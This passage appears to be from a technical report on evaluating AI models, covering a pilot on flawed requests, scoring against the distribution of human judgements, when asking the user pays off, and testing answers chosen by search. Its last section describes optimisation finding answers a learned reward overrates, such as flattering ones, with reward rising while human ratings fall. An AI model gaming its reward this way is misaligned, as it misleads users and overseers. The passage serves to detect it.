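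Bao and colleagues wrote 91 requests that show at least one of these signs and gave them to four models. Only 13.7% of the responses handled the problem fully, and 27.2% handled it at least partly. These rates do not measure how often current models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers chose difficult requests and tested older or smaller models. A model judge also graded each response only once, although the researchers reviewed the judges' reasoning. The pilot does show that a polished answer can hide a mistake, such as a confident announcement of the wrong launch date.

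### Scoring cases on which people disagree

The usual way to score a disputed case is to take the majority's verdict as correct, which discards the disagreement. A better way is to compare the model's estimate with the whole distribution of human judgements. If a share $p$ of people call an answer honest and the model estimates that share as $q$, a suitable penalty is the KL divergence between the two:

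$$p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The penalty is zero only when $q = p$.

| People who say "honest" | Model's estimate | Score by majority verdict | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | Correct | 0 |
| 60% | 99% | Correct | 1.18 |
| 99% | 60% | Correct | 0.46 |
| 99% | 99% | Correct | 0 |

The majority verdict cannot distinguish these four results. The penalty is largest when the model is nearly certain about a case that divides people.

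An overall approval share can still hide which groups disagree. If 90% of nurses and 10% of patients approve of an answer, and there are equal numbers of each, the overall share is 50%, the same as if both groups were evenly split. Testers should therefore compute the penalty for each group as well. They should also ask the same people twice, because some of the apparent disagreement comes from individuals who change their minds. They also need enough judges, since with 25 judges and a true share of 60%, the measured share will often be off by 10 points or more.

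Matching the distribution is a reasonable goal for a model that scores answers, but a chatbot usually has to give one answer. It could instead ask the user a question, which many tests count as unhelpful. Suppose the model thinks one reading of a request is right with probability $p$. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, while asking costs $c$ but then leads to a correct answer. Asking is better if

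$$1 - c > p$$

With $c = 0.1$, the model should ask when its best guess is less than 90% likely to be right. Asking raises its score on a 60–40 case but lowers it on a 99–1 case, so it can't score well by asking about every case.

Asking the user works only if the user can supply the answer. A user knows which launch date they mean, but one user's opinion does not settle what is fair to everyone else. For questions the user cannot settle, testers could give a model credit for describing the disagreement accurately or for referring the decision to the right person.

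### Testing after a search

All of these tests rely on cases that people or models wrote in advance. Zhang and colleagues searched for difficult cases by looking for requests on which models disagree, not for answers that a learned value scores too highly. Testers have to search for those answers themselves and then have people judge the results.

If a system will pick the best of 10,000 answers, testers need to see answers picked this way. A random sample would need about 300,000 answers to include 30 from the top 0.01%, but running the search on 30 requests gives testers 30 selected answers to check. If two-thirds of selected answers are bad, a test of 30 will almost certainly reveal a serious problem.

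The judges should not know which answers won. Testers should mix the winners with ordinary answers and with some clearly good and clearly bad ones, in the same proportions each time. Otherwise the judges' standards may shift as bad answers become rarer, as they did in the experiments on research proposals. The judges also need time and the means to check facts, because a search can find answers that people also overrate, such as flattering ones.

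The search in the test should be at least as strong as the one in actual use. For reinforcement learning, picking the best answer from a large sample may not be enough. By the formula for best-of-n sampling, a KL divergence of 20 corresponds to picking the best of about 1.3 billion answers, which is far too many to test this way. Developers can instead save copies of the model at several points during training and have people judge answers from each copy. If the reward keeps rising from one copy to the next while people's ratings fall, developers should stop at an earlier copy or correct the reward.
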